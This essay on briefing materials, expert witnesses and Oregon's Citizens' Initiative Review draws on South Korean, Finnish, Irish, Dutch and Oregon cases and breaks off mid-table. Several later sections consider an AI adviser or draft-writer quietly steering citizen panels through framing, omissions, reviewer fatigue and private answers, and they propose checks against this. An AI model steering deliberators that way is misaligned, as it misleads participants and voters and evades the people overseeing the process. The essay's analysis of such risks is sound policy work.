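Publishing briefing materials helps to some extent, because outside groups can check them. In South Korea, the Korean Nuclear Society published corrections, with sources and page numbers, on the day the booklet came out. No ordinary participant could have done this. But the booklet was already finished, so the corrections couldn't change it. Publication would help more if organisers released a draft several weeks earlier and set aside time for changes.

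The Korean veto is harder to defend, because one camp used it to prevent experts from checking its arguments. In a press release of 3 August 2017, the society had called for a fact-checking committee under the commission. If the experts had been allowed to check everything, the losing camp might have accused them of bias. But the veto made the booklet more acceptable to one camp by making it less reliable for the participants. Organisers who treat both sides' approval as proof of quality will miss this.

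### Where vetting fails

Vetting can fail even when everyone on the committee is honest, because the committee may lack someone with a relevant view. In South Korea, the government asked whether to finish two reactors, and the briefing booklet had one chapter for and one against. By the end, majorities favoured finishing the reactors but reducing nuclear power in the long run. No chapter argued for that combination, so anyone who supported it had to assemble the case from two chapters written for other purposes.

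Both camps were also national organisations, while the people near the reactors had interests of their own. Huang, Chen and Park (2021), who compared nuclear decisions in Taiwan and South Korea, report that anti-nuclear groups asked for extra weight for young people and local residents, without success. The commission wanted a sample that represented the whole country, so it instead showed participants a video with the views of residents and future generations, which gave residents no power to correct the briefing.

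Offering a group a seat doesn't always solve the problem either. As part of the 2020 process, organisers consulted residents of Gyeongju on expanding spent-fuel storage at the local nuclear plant, and 81.4% were in favour. Anti-nuclear groups objected that people in neighbouring Ulsan had been left out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. The committee's new chair accepted that Ulsan's citizens were stakeholders but said that civic groups there had boycotted the process, the newspaper reported in *Review Committee: "No Issues with Public Discussion on Wolseong MACSTOR Expansion"*. A group that expects to lose may prefer to stay away so that it can still call the result illegitimate. This hurts the participants, whose briefing then lacks the group's corrections.

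Briefing materials can also leave out a fact that is inconvenient for everyone on the committee. Suppose that the reactors and the alternative will both probably cost more than their backers admit. Each camp will attack the other's estimate, but neither has much reason to explain that large energy projects of every kind tend to run over budget. A moderator from the 2017 poll told Joo and colleagues that both camps repeatedly withheld information that the other side could use against them. The moderator added that neither the government nor the commission could supply neutral material that both camps would accept.

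So someone outside the camps should have the job of finding such facts and the authority to include them. The commission could have done this in its own chapters, but it also had to keep both camps from leaving, which gave it a strong reason to avoid anything they both disliked.

Choosing who supervises the briefing is also a problem. A sponsor with a preferred outcome can appoint a committee that looks diverse but contains only mild critics. South Korea tried to prevent this by having academic bodies nominate 17 candidates for the nine-member commission and letting both camps name the people they wanted excluded. But critics cited by Joo and colleagues complained that this mechanical idea of neutrality had produced a commission with almost no understanding of public deliberation. The verification committee noted that even the scientist responsible for deliberation wasn't an expert on energy.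 If both camps can exclude candidates, those who remain will tend to be people who have never taken a position, and many won't know enough to recognise a misleading comparison of electricity prices.

The government also kept important decisions for itself. Huang and colleagues report that it set the three-month limit partly so that the poll wouldn't delay a national electricity plan. A tight schedule gives more leverage to anyone willing to cause delays, as the dispute over the booklet showed. A sponsor who sets the schedule can also influence the briefing without editing it.

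People still argue over who sits on such committees. In 2026, critics of the expert committee for South Korea's next electricity plan counted six members from civic groups and one from the nuclear field, according to Asia Business Daily's *Electricity Plan Experts '6 From Civic Groups vs 1 From Nuclear'*. That committee wasn't running a Deliberative Poll, but a briefing committee chosen the same way would face the same complaint.

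### When an AI system writes the first draft

South Korea's booklet was late because people who distrusted each other had to write it. An organiser in a hurry could instead ask an AI system for a complete draft and send it to the advisory committee for corrections. The system could produce 70 fluent pages with sources within minutes, probably in a fairer tone than either side would use. The committee would still have the final say, at least formally.

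Reviewers mostly respond to what is on the page. The Korean Nuclear Society explained its objections to 15 passages in its opponents' chapter, and in every case it wanted something deleted or corrected. That was reasonable, because the society could use its own chapter to cover anything its opponents had left out. Members who review a single AI-written draft have no such chapter, so they have to notice omissions while they check the text.

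This helps a capable adviser steer the outcome, whether for its own ends or its operator's. It can divide the subject into chapters that make one option look natural, or spend four pages on a minor risk. The nuclear industry's representative will correct the sentences about reactors and the environmentalist will correct those about solar panels, but both may leave the structure unchanged. Their approval also makes participants more likely to trust the text.

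Fatigue makes this worse. Committee members have other work, while the system can produce a clean new version in response to thirty comments the same afternoon. Careful members then have to reread the whole document, because a change in one section can alter the emphasis of another. By the fifth version, most of them will probably look only at the passages they complained about, so any remaining bias is likely to stay.

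Organisers could reduce the risk by having each committee member list the facts, options and arguments that the briefing must include before anyone sees a draft. The committee would then compare the draft with these lists, which is easier than spotting omissions from memory and limits the draft's influence on what members think matters. This wouldn't reveal a fact that no member knew or wanted to mention.

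Alternatively, the camps could continue writing their own chapters, with an AI system only shortening them and pointing out contradictions between them. In South Korea, such a tool might have shown before printing that one camp was counting in dollars and the other in yen. Each camp would have to approve the shortened version of its own chapter, and would know better than anyone what had been cut. This would be slower than accepting a finished draft, and the camps could still hold up the process as they did in 2017, but the system would have much less influence over what the briefing contains.

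## Does a balanced set of expert witnesses stop experts from steering a panel?

Participants learn a lot from live answers, and no committee can correct an answer before the expert gives it. Organisers try to limit the risk that an expert will steer the panel by balancing the witnesses. If a panel hears both a reactor engineer and an anti-nuclear campaigner, each can mention what the other leaves out, and members can question both.

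A balanced set of expert witnesses seems to limit the influence of any one human expert fairly well. It does less to limit influence that all the experts share, and much of what makes it work is missing when the witness is an AI system.

### Who chooses the witnesses

In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) rank five ways of choosing witnesses and prefer those that give panel members more say. They rank last letting the body that commissioned the panel recommend the witnesses, since a government that wants a nuclear reactor can recommend experts who want one too. At a 2007 citizens' summit on climate change in England, the organisers gave the government's speaker 20 minutes and gave speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia five minutes. Nobody presented an opposing argument, although the summit was part of the consultation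 on the government's climate bill.

An advisory group guards against a sponsor's favourites by taking the choice of witnesses away from the sponsor. *7. Generative learning*, part of a set of standards from the British participation charity Involve, recommends such a group and adds that organisers sometimes appoint an expert lead, someone known for knowledge and impartiality who advises on speakers and materials. The lead guards against witnesses who balance each other but don't know the subject. However, panel members will still hear only the positions that the group thought of, and the lead's opinion of which researchers are serious can decide who gets to speak.

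Organisers can also let stakeholders nominate witnesses, so that neither camp can complain that someone else chose a weak spokesman for it. But this favours the camp with better speakers, and neither camp will nominate a witness whose testimony would be awkward for both.

Members have the most control when they choose the witnesses themselves. In 2016 a jury of 50 people in South Australia considered the nuclear fuel cycle and picked its witnesses from 85 people who had made submissions to a royal commission. A second jury of 350 picked from 200 candidates, 160 suggested by a stakeholder group and 40 by the jurors. Letting members choose guards against steering by organisers or rival camps. But new members may not know what they need to hear, and they may choose witnesses who agree with them. Several longer juries therefore let the organisers choose the early witnesses and the members choose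 later ones. Involve considers it essential that members set their own questions, but only desirable that they choose some of the witnesses.

Whatever the method, balance depends a lot on who is available, and a few refusals can easily make a balanced list of witnesses lopsided. For three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms, the organisers wanted one neutral witness, two in favour and two against at each. They approached 25 people to get seven. All seven were men, and one sat on the project's own board and stepped in because nobody else could be found. The organisers paid only expenses. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues suspect that this favours people with strong views, which would help explain why neutral witnesses are so hard to recruit.

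Outsiders can rarely check how organisers choose the experts. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) examines the public reports of 23 British mini-publics on climate change. Every report gave some information about the citizens who took part, which lets readers judge whether they resembled the public. But no report explained in detail how the organisers had chosen the experts or the people who oversaw them, so readers can't find out who kept a witness off the list or why.

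### Changing the order of the experts

The most direct test of whether witnesses steer a panel is *Expert hearings in mini-publics* (Leino and colleagues, 2022), which studied a Finnish online mini-public on the country's Covid-19 measures, held over a weekend in March 2021. Seventy people completed it, in two groups of 35. On Saturday group A questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while group B questioned an epidemiologist and the doctor in charge of a city's pandemic response. On Sunday the groups swapped experts. Members wrote their questions in small groups, heard each expert answer for about two minutes, and then discussed the answers. They filled in surveys before the event and at the end of each day.

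In their presentations, the lawyer and the sociologist stressed basic rights and were more critical of strict, mandatory measures, while the health experts worried about people ignoring the rules. If experts steer panels, group B should have been keener on restrictions by Saturday evening, and it should still have been keener on Sunday if first impressions last.

Neither happened. On a 50-point index of support for five restrictions, group A rose by 2.40 points on Saturday and group B by 1.74, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one expected. Over the whole weekend, the groups rose by 2.74 and 2.40 points respectively. They may have been reacting to news of rising infections. The participants finished at about 38.8, and a separate sample of people who hadn't deliberated scored 38.9 at around the same time.

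One result looks more like steering. After hearing the health experts, group B moved 0.46 points on a five-point scale towards favouring clear government orders over recommendations. After hearing the lawyer and the sociologist, it moved 0.63 points back. Balance is meant to work this way, with the second pair of experts undoing the influence of the first. But group A heard the same four people and hardly moved on either day, so group B's swing may have been chance.

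A sample this small could also have missed effects that matter. Judging by the standard errors that Leino and colleagues report, the final difference between the groups has a margin of error of about three points either way on the index, which is equivalent to six points on a 100-point scale. On the 100-point scale, the experiment could reliably detect only an order effect of about nine points or more. It would very probably have detected an effect the size of the 14-point shift that AI persuaders produced in the British experiments. A five-point effect could decide a close vote on a reactor, but the experiment would have missed an effect of that size about two times in three.

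By Sunday evening both groups had heard the same experts, so the experiment provides better evidence about the order of witnesses than about their selection. If all four experts had left something out, both groups would have missed it. The members were also unusually well educated (64% had a high level of education, compared with 23% of the population), and no decision depended on them.

Leino and colleagues suggest that the experts had little influence because members wrote the questions and the experts hadn't seen them beforehand. There was no lecture and no briefing document. The explanation is plausible, and other organisers could easily copy the format. But members were told to ask questions that these particular experts could answer, so whoever picked the experts had already influenced what members asked. They asked the lawyer and the sociologist about emergency powers and the side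 effects of restrictions, and the health experts about vaccines and virus variants.

### Removing the expert

Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* (2026) reports a larger experiment with a simpler comparison. Nesta, a British research foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services. Half the workshops included a question session with an independent AI expert. All showed the same nine short animated videos, which experts had helped to make and independent reviewers had checked for balance and accuracy.

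Attitudes moved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale with or without the expert. Participants rated the quality of deliberation at 4.76 out of 5 in both cases, which left little room for a question session to raise the rating. They enjoyed the sessions with the expert slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Nesta's explanation is that the videos left the live expert little to add, because they answered the questions its researchers had already found participants would want to ask. If that is right, the experts who helped make the videos may have influenced participants a good deal, and the experiment couldn't detect it because everyone watched the same videos. It also couldn't test what happens when a witness disagrees with the videos, since there was only one live expert, on one topic. Nesta didn't measure how much people learned, and it accepts that live questions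 might matter more where experts disagree.

A nuclear panel is such a case. Thorough, vetted material might still make its members depend less on whoever answers their questions afterwards, including an AI adviser. Organisers could test this cheaply by giving some tables both the videos and the adviser, and others only the videos.

### Experts supply the proposals

Witnesses who don't shift opinions on a fixed question may still determine which recommendations a panel considers. Evidence comes from the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which heard 21 speakers on climate change in 2017. Some were scientists or policymakers, and others described their own experience of tackling the problem. Muradova, Walker and Colli, writing for Climate Strategies, traced the speakers' proposals into the assembly's final recommendations. Speakers who communicated clearly were more successful at getting proposals adopted.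 Experts did better when they offered many different proposals, while the other speakers did better when they concentrated on a few.

They think experts can credibly cover many points because they draw on professional knowledge, while a personal story supports only one or two. With so few speakers, other explanations are possible. Several experts often made similar proposals, so repetition may have mattered more than the number of proposals. Still, the result resembles the AI experiments, where persuasion was linked to the number of claims, and an AI witness could easily offer forty proposals.

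*Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* compares the Irish assembly with a Dutch online exercise in which more than 10,000 people weighed climate policies using experts' estimates of their effects. In both, how organisers staged and scripted the experts' contribution brought some options into consideration and excluded others. Balancing the witnesses does little to prevent this, since an engineer and a campaigner may both leave out an option such as home insulation.

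Müller, Kennedy and Maher, in *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, studied more than 380,000 transcribed words from the Irish assembly's discussions between 2016 and 2018. The topics that experts raised tended to come up in later discussions but did not dominate them. Some of this overlap would exist anyway because experts and members followed the same agenda, and counting topics doesn't show what anyone concluded. Members also reacted less strongly to testimony from women, so giving witnesses equal time may still leave them with quite unequal influence.

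Newig, in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, reviewed 92 empirical studies and found substantial evidence that experts influence what citizens discuss and recommend. Their influence was strongest when time was short, the subject was very technical, or organisers chose the experts opaquely or from too narrow a range. Where members had plenty of time and heard competing experts, they reinterpreted the evidence and reached their own judgments. Newig doesn't regard influence as a problem in itself, which is sensible, since experts are invited to inform the discussion.

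### When members choose their own experts

The Netherlands went unusually far in letting assembly members choose their own information and experts. Its national climate assembly of 175 people met from January to September 2025 to discuss how the Dutch should eat, travel and use goods. *'Your voice has been heard'* reports that members made these choices as far as possible, while an independent advisory board looked after the balance. The climate minister, Hermans (2025), told parliament that the assembly's chair would report every two months on the knowledge members had received.

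The Dutch interior ministry summarised an independent evaluation in *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad* (2026). The evaluators thought the organisers had done well at providing reliable and diverse knowledge, which was hard on such a polarised subject. The ministry credits the members' control over information and experts with bringing in different perspectives.

The economist Richard Tol, one of the experts the assembly heard, was more critical. In *Burgerberaad of boerenbedrog*, he objects to the organisers' fact-check of three claims by the science journalist Marcel Crok, one of them about whether European climate policy is worth its cost. According to Tol, the draft cited a study that supported Crok, and when Crok pointed this out, the organisers dropped the study and kept their verdict. This is only one side's account of the dispute, but it identifies a power that organisers keep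 even when members pick the experts. They decide which statements need correcting, and their corrections probably carry more weight than a rival witness's.

Letting members choose their information and experts may do more for public trust than for balance. Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, in *The Experts the People Want*, tested the effect on trust in a survey experiment about the Dutch assembly. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that the members had decided which information they received and which experts they invited. The other half read only that experts had informed the members. The reasoning is that outsiders may suspect organisers of steering the process through the experts they choose, and may trust the same information more if the members asked for it.

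If so, letting members choose would help the losing side accept the result. But the respondents judge a description of the process, so we can't tell from their trust whether the members chose well. The effect can also only reach people who know how the assembly worked, and the ministry concedes that only a small part of the Dutch public has heard of it.

### Putting an AI system in the witness chair

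An AI witness is a capable adviser that answers the members' questions alongside human experts or instead of them. Such a witness could do more harm than the Finnish result suggests, even if members write the questions, because the Finnish witnesses were few and slow, members knew who they were, and everyone in a group heard the same answers. None of this is true of an AI system that each member consults privately.

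Hearing answers together is probably the most important safeguard. When the epidemiologist answered, 35 people listened and then discussed the answer over the afternoon, so anyone who noticed a gap could tell the others. If the 100 members of the nuclear panel each question an AI separately, they get 100 different sets of answers. A member who hears nothing about waste has no way of knowing that people at the next table heard a lot about it.

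If organisers published every exchange to the whole panel, and each member asked 15 questions and got a 250-word answer to each, the log would run to 375,000 words, about as long as the Irish transcripts that Müller and colleagues needed software to analyse. It would be more practical to copy the Finnish format. Small groups would agree on questions, the system would answer each one once on a shared screen, and human experts would then say what it had left out. The drawback is that members could no longer ask privately about things they are embarrassed to ask in public.

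Public questions would also slow the system down. A Finnish expert took 10 to 13 questions in a session, at two minutes each, so participants heard at most about 26 minutes from any one expert. A person can say about 300 words in two minutes. The AI persuaders in the British experiments wrote about that much per message, almost instantly, and could do so for every participant at once. Organisers can limit the number and length of the answers and schedule discussion after each batch. They can also limit the number of proposals, which seems wise given the Irish result.

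Human experts' limited expertise also helps panel members, and this benefit is harder to copy with AI. The professor of law didn't answer questions about virus variants, so members could see where the professor's expertise stopped and whose perspective they were getting. An AI system will answer both legal and virus questions in the same confident tone. Organisers could restrict it to a stated field, but that limit would depend on their instructions, not on what the system knows. Asking one system to speak first as a lawyer and then as an epidemiologist also doesn't produce two independent witnesses.

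Organisers can identify an AI adviser more easily than they can make it accountable. They can publish the model's name and version, its instructions and the name of whoever runs it, and keep all of these fixed throughout the panel. An expert who misleads a panel in public risks her reputation with colleagues, and opponents can look up what she has said before. An AI system has no career to lose, so a person has to answer for it, such as a named organiser who must explain errors to the advisory group. The company behind the model also has a reputation, but one slanted answer among thousands is unlikely to damage it. Accountability also works only when someone notices the problem. Human experts get away with omissions too, but they speak in front of a rival who could point them out.

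Members can also take a human witness's interests into account. They know that the wind developer wants wind farms. An AI system has no employer in the industry and no campaign behind it, so it may look like the neutral witness that the Scottish organisers struggled to find. It is also always available, so organisers who are short of a witness will be tempted to use it. When the Scottish organisers ran out of candidates, they could at least tell the jurors that a witness sat on the project's board. If they used an AI system, they would need to tell the jurors who wrote its instructions.

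## What do Oregon's citizen reviews and official voters' pamphlets show?

Vetted briefings and balanced witnesses protect a few hundred people at most. When a whole electorate votes on a ballot measure, as happens in many American states, nearly everyone decides at home. Oregon has tried two ways of getting balanced information to these voters. The state mails an official pamphlet to every household. For several elections starting in 2010, the pamphlet also included a page by a panel of citizens who had spent days studying a measure.

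### How Oregon writes its pamphlet

Some ballot measures are initiatives, which citizens propose by collecting signatures, and others come from the legislature. For each measure, Oregon's voters' pamphlet contains the full text, an official summary, a cost estimate, an explanatory statement, and arguments from the public. About 80% of the state's voters say they use it when deciding how to vote, according to Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*.

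The current rules are in a manual attached to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Temporary Administrative Order* (2026). The explanatory statement must be simple, impartial and no longer than 500 words. A committee of five writes it for each measure. For an initiative, the petitioners appoint two members, and the Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, appoints two opponents of the measure. These four choose a fifth, or the Secretary of State does so if they can't agree. The public can suggest changes at a hearing, and anyone dissatisfied with the result can ask the Oregon Supreme Court for a different version.

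As in South Korea, people from both camps help write the text, but in Oregon neither camp can block it. Three of the committee's five members can adopt the text, and if the committee adopts nothing, the state prints a statement by the Legislative Counsel Committee instead. A Korean camp could delay the 2017 booklet for nearly two weeks partly because the commission had no alternative text.

The fifth member decides whenever the two sides disagree, so it matters a lot who that member is. The sides also aren't quite equal, because petitioners pick their own representatives while an elected official picks the opponents. This may be justified, since a new proposal often has no organised opposition yet. But an official who liked the measure could appoint mild critics, and an appeal to the Supreme Court would then help only if another opponent noticed the problem quickly. In the 2026 timetable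 for the November election, the deadline for challenging the revised statement was five days after the deadline for the statement itself.

The committee that estimates a measure's cost consists of the Secretary of State, the State Treasurer, the heads of two state departments, and an expert in local government finance chosen by the other four. It includes no campaigners. People can challenge the estimate in court only for a breach of procedure, not because they think the figure is wrong. This probably spares the court many arguments about economics. But under such a rule, the Korean Nuclear Society couldn't have gone to court over electricity prices converted into dollars, and much of the disagreement about a nuclear plant is about cost.

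### Arguments at $1,200 each

Anyone can submit an argument of up to 325 words for or against a measure by paying $1,200 or collecting the signatures of 500 voters. Elections staff check that the author has named the right measure and the right side, and that any endorsers have either agreed or said the quoted words in public. The manual doesn't require them to check whether the argument is true.

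This makes it fairly easy to get a view into the pamphlet, but the number of arguments on each side depends on money and organisation. A campaign for a proposed 2026 ballot measure to ban nearly all killing of animals raised more than $300,000 (Maldonado, 2026, *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot*). At the pamphlet's prices, that sum would buy 250 arguments, or about 80,000 words. If opponents could afford only three, a voter reading the pamphlet might conclude that nearly everyone supported the measure.

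A computer program randomly orders the arguments on each side in Oregon's pamphlet, so nobody can pay to be listed first. But the arguments in favour always come before those against, and every household gets the same pamphlet, so any advantage from coming first does not average out across voters. South Korea's commission reversed the order of the camps' chapters in half its booklets to deal with this problem.

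California's Elections Code is stricter. Each side gets one argument and one rebuttal, so neither side can buy more space. The state also puts the whole pamphlet on public display for 20 days before printing, when any voter can ask a court to change or delete text. The court will do so if there is clear and convincing proof that the text is false or misleading and the change won't substantially disrupt printing. Voters can also use this process to challenge what the campaigns write, which they can't do through Oregon's appeal of the explanatory statement.

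The threat of a court challenge deters false claims because a campaign that prints one risks an embarrassing correction just before the election. It does much less to deter a misleading selection of true claims. A challenger also has to find the error, hire a lawyer and file within 20 days, which is much easier for a large campaign than for a few villagers near a proposed reactor.

### How the Citizens' Initiative Review works

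The second method is the Citizens' Initiative Review. John Gastil, a communication scholar, proposed it in a book in 2000, building on the citizens' juries that Ned Crosby had developed in the 1970s. Oregon's legislature authorised a trial in 2010 and made the review permanent a year later. A commission picks the initiatives to review. According to the Oregon Legislature's website, its members are former panel members, moderators and governor's appointees.

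Knobloch and colleagues followed the two reviews of 2012. For each, the nonprofit Healthy Democracy drew 24 voters by lot, matching the electorate on age, sex, education, party and several other characteristics. On Monday the panel learned about the process and the measure. On Tuesday the two campaigns made their cases and answered each other. On Wednesday the panel questioned witnesses it had picked from a list drawn up jointly by the organisers and campaigns. The campaigns returned on Thursday, and the panel then wrote a one-page Citizens' Statement for the pamphlet. The page began with neutral findings and also gave the majority's and minority's reasons, with the number of members on each side.

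The panels were willing to print facts that hurt the side they favoured. One panel in 2012 voted 19–5 for a measure to spend corporate tax refunds on schools. Yet its page opened with a warning that the measure couldn't guarantee schools more money, because the legislature could move their existing funds elsewhere. *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) suggests that voters were unlikely to learn this from tax reformers or education campaigners. In South Korea, both camps withheld facts that their opponents could use. A citizens' panel has no campaign to win, so it can print such a fact if someone mentions it during the week.

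In 2014 the organisers cut the panels to 20 people and four days. They also largely dropped neutral witnesses, who were expensive to recruit and whose neutrality the campaigns sometimes disputed. Members mostly edited and ranked a list of claims from the campaigns instead of writing their own findings. Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, see advantages in the new format because rival advocates sat side by side and could challenge each other immediately. But they suspect that without neutral witnesses some members had trouble resolving contradictory claims. The share of members who felt they had definitely learned enough to decide fell from 90% in 2010 to 71% in 2014, though the topics had also become more technical.

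### What readers learn

In 2012 Knobloch and colleagues randomly assigned 400 Oregon voters to read the panel's page on the school funding measure, the paid arguments, the official explanatory and financial statements, or nothing. Those who read the panel's page answered about four of ten factual questions correctly, twice as many as those who read nothing. They also did better than those who read the official statements or the paid arguments.

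The largest test, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), pools experiments on 13 reviews in Oregon and four other states between 2010 and 2018, with 10,872 voters and 82 factual claims. Reading a panel's page raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points, from 44%, though another figure in the paper implies a rise of 16 points. It also reduced the share of wrong answers by about 8 points. Accuracy improved on 12 of the 13 measures, but the average effect across all 13 was small, at 0.18 standard deviations.

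The comparison with official guides is more relevant for a state that already prints one. Readers of the panel's page got 50% of the answers right, while readers of the official guide got 44%. People who read both got about 60%, compared with 49% for those who read only the guide. Gastil and colleagues think official authors worry so much about neutrality that they fall back on technical language and say little about what a policy would do. If so, citizens may write more useful pages because they don't have to protect an official's reputation for neutrality.

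The researchers had enough answers to detect a moderate effect on 69 claims. Readers became more accurate on 33 of them, didn't clearly change on 33, and became less accurate on three. After correction for the number of claims tested, 21 of the gains and none of the losses remained statistically significant.

The study also tested for motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept information that suits one's politics and reject the rest. Motivated reasoning should have led Democrats and Republicans to learn different things from the page, but both parties gained about equally. This is encouraging for efforts to inform a divided public, though it was a fairly easy test. The parties started with almost the same level of knowledge, and the claim-by-claim analysis covered only labels on genetically modified food, an issue on which few people have strong party loyalties. Gastil and colleagues also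 suggest that the page made readers want to be accurate, but the evidence is thin. It rests mainly on one claim where Republicans caught up, and that result disappears after the same correction.

People in these experiments were shown the page, whereas voters at home have to come across it. In 2014, about 36% of Oregon voters read a Citizens' Statement before voting. Two reports from the research team give different estimates for 2012, one about a quarter and the other around half. According to a presentation on the Oregon Legislature's website, between 27% and 44% of readers across four measures said the statement had made no difference to them.

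### Does the page inform votes or steer them?

The strongest evidence that a panel can change votes comes from the first review, in 2010, of Measure 73. The measure proposed a minimum of 25 years in prison for certain repeated sex crimes and 90 days for repeated drunk driving. Support was 67% to 73% in a September phone survey. The panel heard from crime victims on both sides and voted 21–3 against the measure. On its page, reprinted in the Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021), the panel argued that longer mandatory sentences deter few people, would cost $238 million over ten years, and might pressure innocent defendants into pleading guilty.

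Shortly before the election, the researchers surveyed 431 Oregonians who hadn't yet voted or read the pamphlet, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read nothing, one read a bland letter about the pamphlet, one read the official summary and cost estimate, and one read the panel's page. Gastil reports that about two-thirds of voters in the first three groups planned to support the measure, compared with about 40% of those who read the panel's page. With about 108 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

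Many participants had also stated their position in August. Among those who supported the measure then, 71% still did after reading the panel's page, compared with 88% in the other groups. Among those who were undecided in August, 78% ended up opposed, compared with 47% in the other groups.

This may reflect learning. Tougher sentences for sex offenders can lose their appeal once people hear about the cost and the plea bargains, and the panel itself had turned against the measure after a week of evidence. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) found that reading the page changed people's knowledge and how they weighed values against each other, as well as their votes. A separate phone survey also linked reading the page to opposing the measure, though some of its results were mixed.

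But in the pooled 2023 study, Measure 73 was the only one of the 13 measures on which readers showed no gain in factual accuracy, even though its page had the largest reported effect on votes. The two papers may have scored answers differently. Readers may also have learned things that the questions didn't cover, or thought harder about whether longer sentences were worth the money. Or they may have seen that 21 of 24 ordinary citizens opposed the measure and followed them.

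The experiment can't separate these explanations because the page contained both the reasons and the vote count. Organisers can leave out the count, as two local reviews did in 2014. Randomly giving some voters a page with the count and others the same page without it would be an inexpensive way to find out how much of the effect comes from voters following the panel.

Voters can reasonably follow the panel, since its members have studied the question and most voters haven't. But the panel's vote is a poor guide when it is nearly split. In 2014, panels in Oregon and Colorado both considered mandatory labels on genetically modified food and heard some of the same advocates. Oregon's panel voted 11–9 against the labels and Colorado's voted 11–9 in favour. Chance could easily explain the difference. Even if 55% of Oregonians would have favoured labels after a full review, a random panel of 20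 would have had a majority against them about one time in four.

Oregon's labelling measure then failed, with 50.5% of voters against it, and Gastil and colleagues think the review may have decided the outcome. If 36% of voters read the page, a net shift of about 1.5 percentage points among them would have been enough to change the result. The statewide result may therefore have depended on which 20 people the lottery picked.

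Measure 73 passed anyway, with 57% of the vote. Gastil says nobody can calculate how much the page reduced support for the measure. He also says nobody can prove that readers voted better, because there is no neutral judge of what a better vote would be.

Gastil proposed the reviews and has led much of the research on them, so replication by people with no stake in the idea would be valuable.

### Why the reviews stopped

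Oregon made the review permanent without guaranteeing it a budget. The Oregon Legislature's *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* requires the commission to check four months before each general election whether its account has enough money. If it doesn't, the commission may not convene any panels that year. The commission also has to pay the state for printing the citizens' page.

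Private money has supported the citizen reviews from the start. Crosby and his partner in the project, Benn, set up and funded Healthy Democracy's Oregon organisation, according to Philanthropy Northwest's *Bright Spot in Oregon*. A matching grant from the Democracy Fund, a foundation, paid for part of the 2014 expansion.

The last statewide review seems to have taken place in 2016. Gastil wrote in about 2017 that Oregon had held reviews in every even-numbered year since 2010, and the Oregon Secretary of State's manual lists the commission as on hiatus as of 2018. In 2023 Representative Mannix, a Republican with five successful ballot measures, introduced *House Bill 2125* in the Oregon Legislature, which would have abolished both the commission and the official cost estimates. The commission is still in the legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*, so that part of the bill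 evidently didn't become law.

There was no review in 2026 either. Even a well-funded commission would have had nothing to study, because it can review only initiatives and none qualified for the ballot. VanderHart (2026) reported in July, in *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn’t make November ballot*, that the animal-rights petition, the only one that came close, didn't have enough valid signatures. According to a column in News From The States, the previous Oregon ballot without initiatives was in 1966.

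### Giving the panel an AI adviser

A state that revived the reviews would have good reason to consider an AI adviser, which would cost much less than the neutral witnesses Oregon dropped and could answer questions late into the evening. The adviser might also bring up facts that both campaigns would prefer to leave out.

The panel could then filter what the AI system tells voters. Its members would question the system for several days, with both campaigns present to dispute the answers, and would pass on only what they found convincing. The 2026 manual limits a Citizens' Statement to 250 words, so the system couldn't overwhelm voters with claims. Everyone would also read the same fixed text, so critics could check it, which they can't do with millions of private conversations.

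But the panel would also be an efficient target. Someone trying to change a state's vote with AI would normally have to reach many people, and most of the effect on each of them would fade within weeks. With a review, the adviser would need to influence only 20 people, just before they wrote the page that the state prints and mails to every household. Voters might also trust conclusions from their fellow citizens more than the same words from a chatbot.

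In a panel split 11–9, the majority reverses if two of its members switch sides. If AI won over the 11 at the rate it won over opponents in the British experiments, one conversation with each would convert about five of them. Campaigners in the room should make that harder, since participants in those experiments heard no reply from the other side. The adviser could also influence which findings come first on the page without changing the vote.

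The 2014 format would make this easier. Members who edit a ready-made list of claims, like a committee correcting an AI system's first draft, are likely to miss what isn't on the list. It would be safer for them to hear the campaigns and write their own provisional findings before the adviser answers anything. The organisers could then publish the provisional and final findings with the adviser's answers, so the campaigns could see what changed and object before printing.

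Organisers could check more thoroughly by running two panels on the same measure and giving only one of them the adviser. Two panels can reach opposite votes by chance, as Oregon and Colorado showed, so organisers would learn more from comparing the panels' findings than their votes. If an important finding appeared on only one panel's page, both panels could re-examine the evidence for it. Running a second panel would roughly double the cost of a programme that Oregon has struggled to fund even once every two years.

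A state could also let voters challenge the page in court. Oregon's manual describes an appeal against the explanatory statement but none against a Citizens' Statement. California's standard would let a judge remove a false claim that the adviser had passed to the panel, although it wouldn't help much with an omission.

The panel's source of funding matters more once an AI system is involved. Organisers who depend on donations would find it hard to turn down a free AI adviser, or to insist on seeing the instructions it came with. Public funding would let them choose a different adviser, though it wouldn't make that adviser neutral.

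## Who decides which positions count as sides?

Oregon can balance its pamphlet because a ballot measure has two obvious sides, yes and no. The organisers of a citizens' panel usually have to decide for themselves which positions count as sides. Until someone does, a committee can't check a briefing for balance, and nobody can choose opposing witnesses or assign sides to rival AI advisers. Whoever makes this decision has a lot of influence over the outcome, even if every later step is fair.

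### Two lists for one power plant

Suppose the nuclear panel's country has four ageing reactors and the government proposes to add two. The government presents the panel with two sides and gives each five of the ten hours of hearings. One side wants both new reactors, which would leave six running in 2045. The other wants to keep the existing four and build none. A member who sees merit in both will probably look for a compromise, such as building one reactor, for a total of five.

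Now suppose the organisers had listed five positions instead and given each of them two hours.

| Position | Reactors running in 2045 |
|---|---|
| Build both new reactors | 6 |
| Build none, keep the old four, add wind power | 4 |
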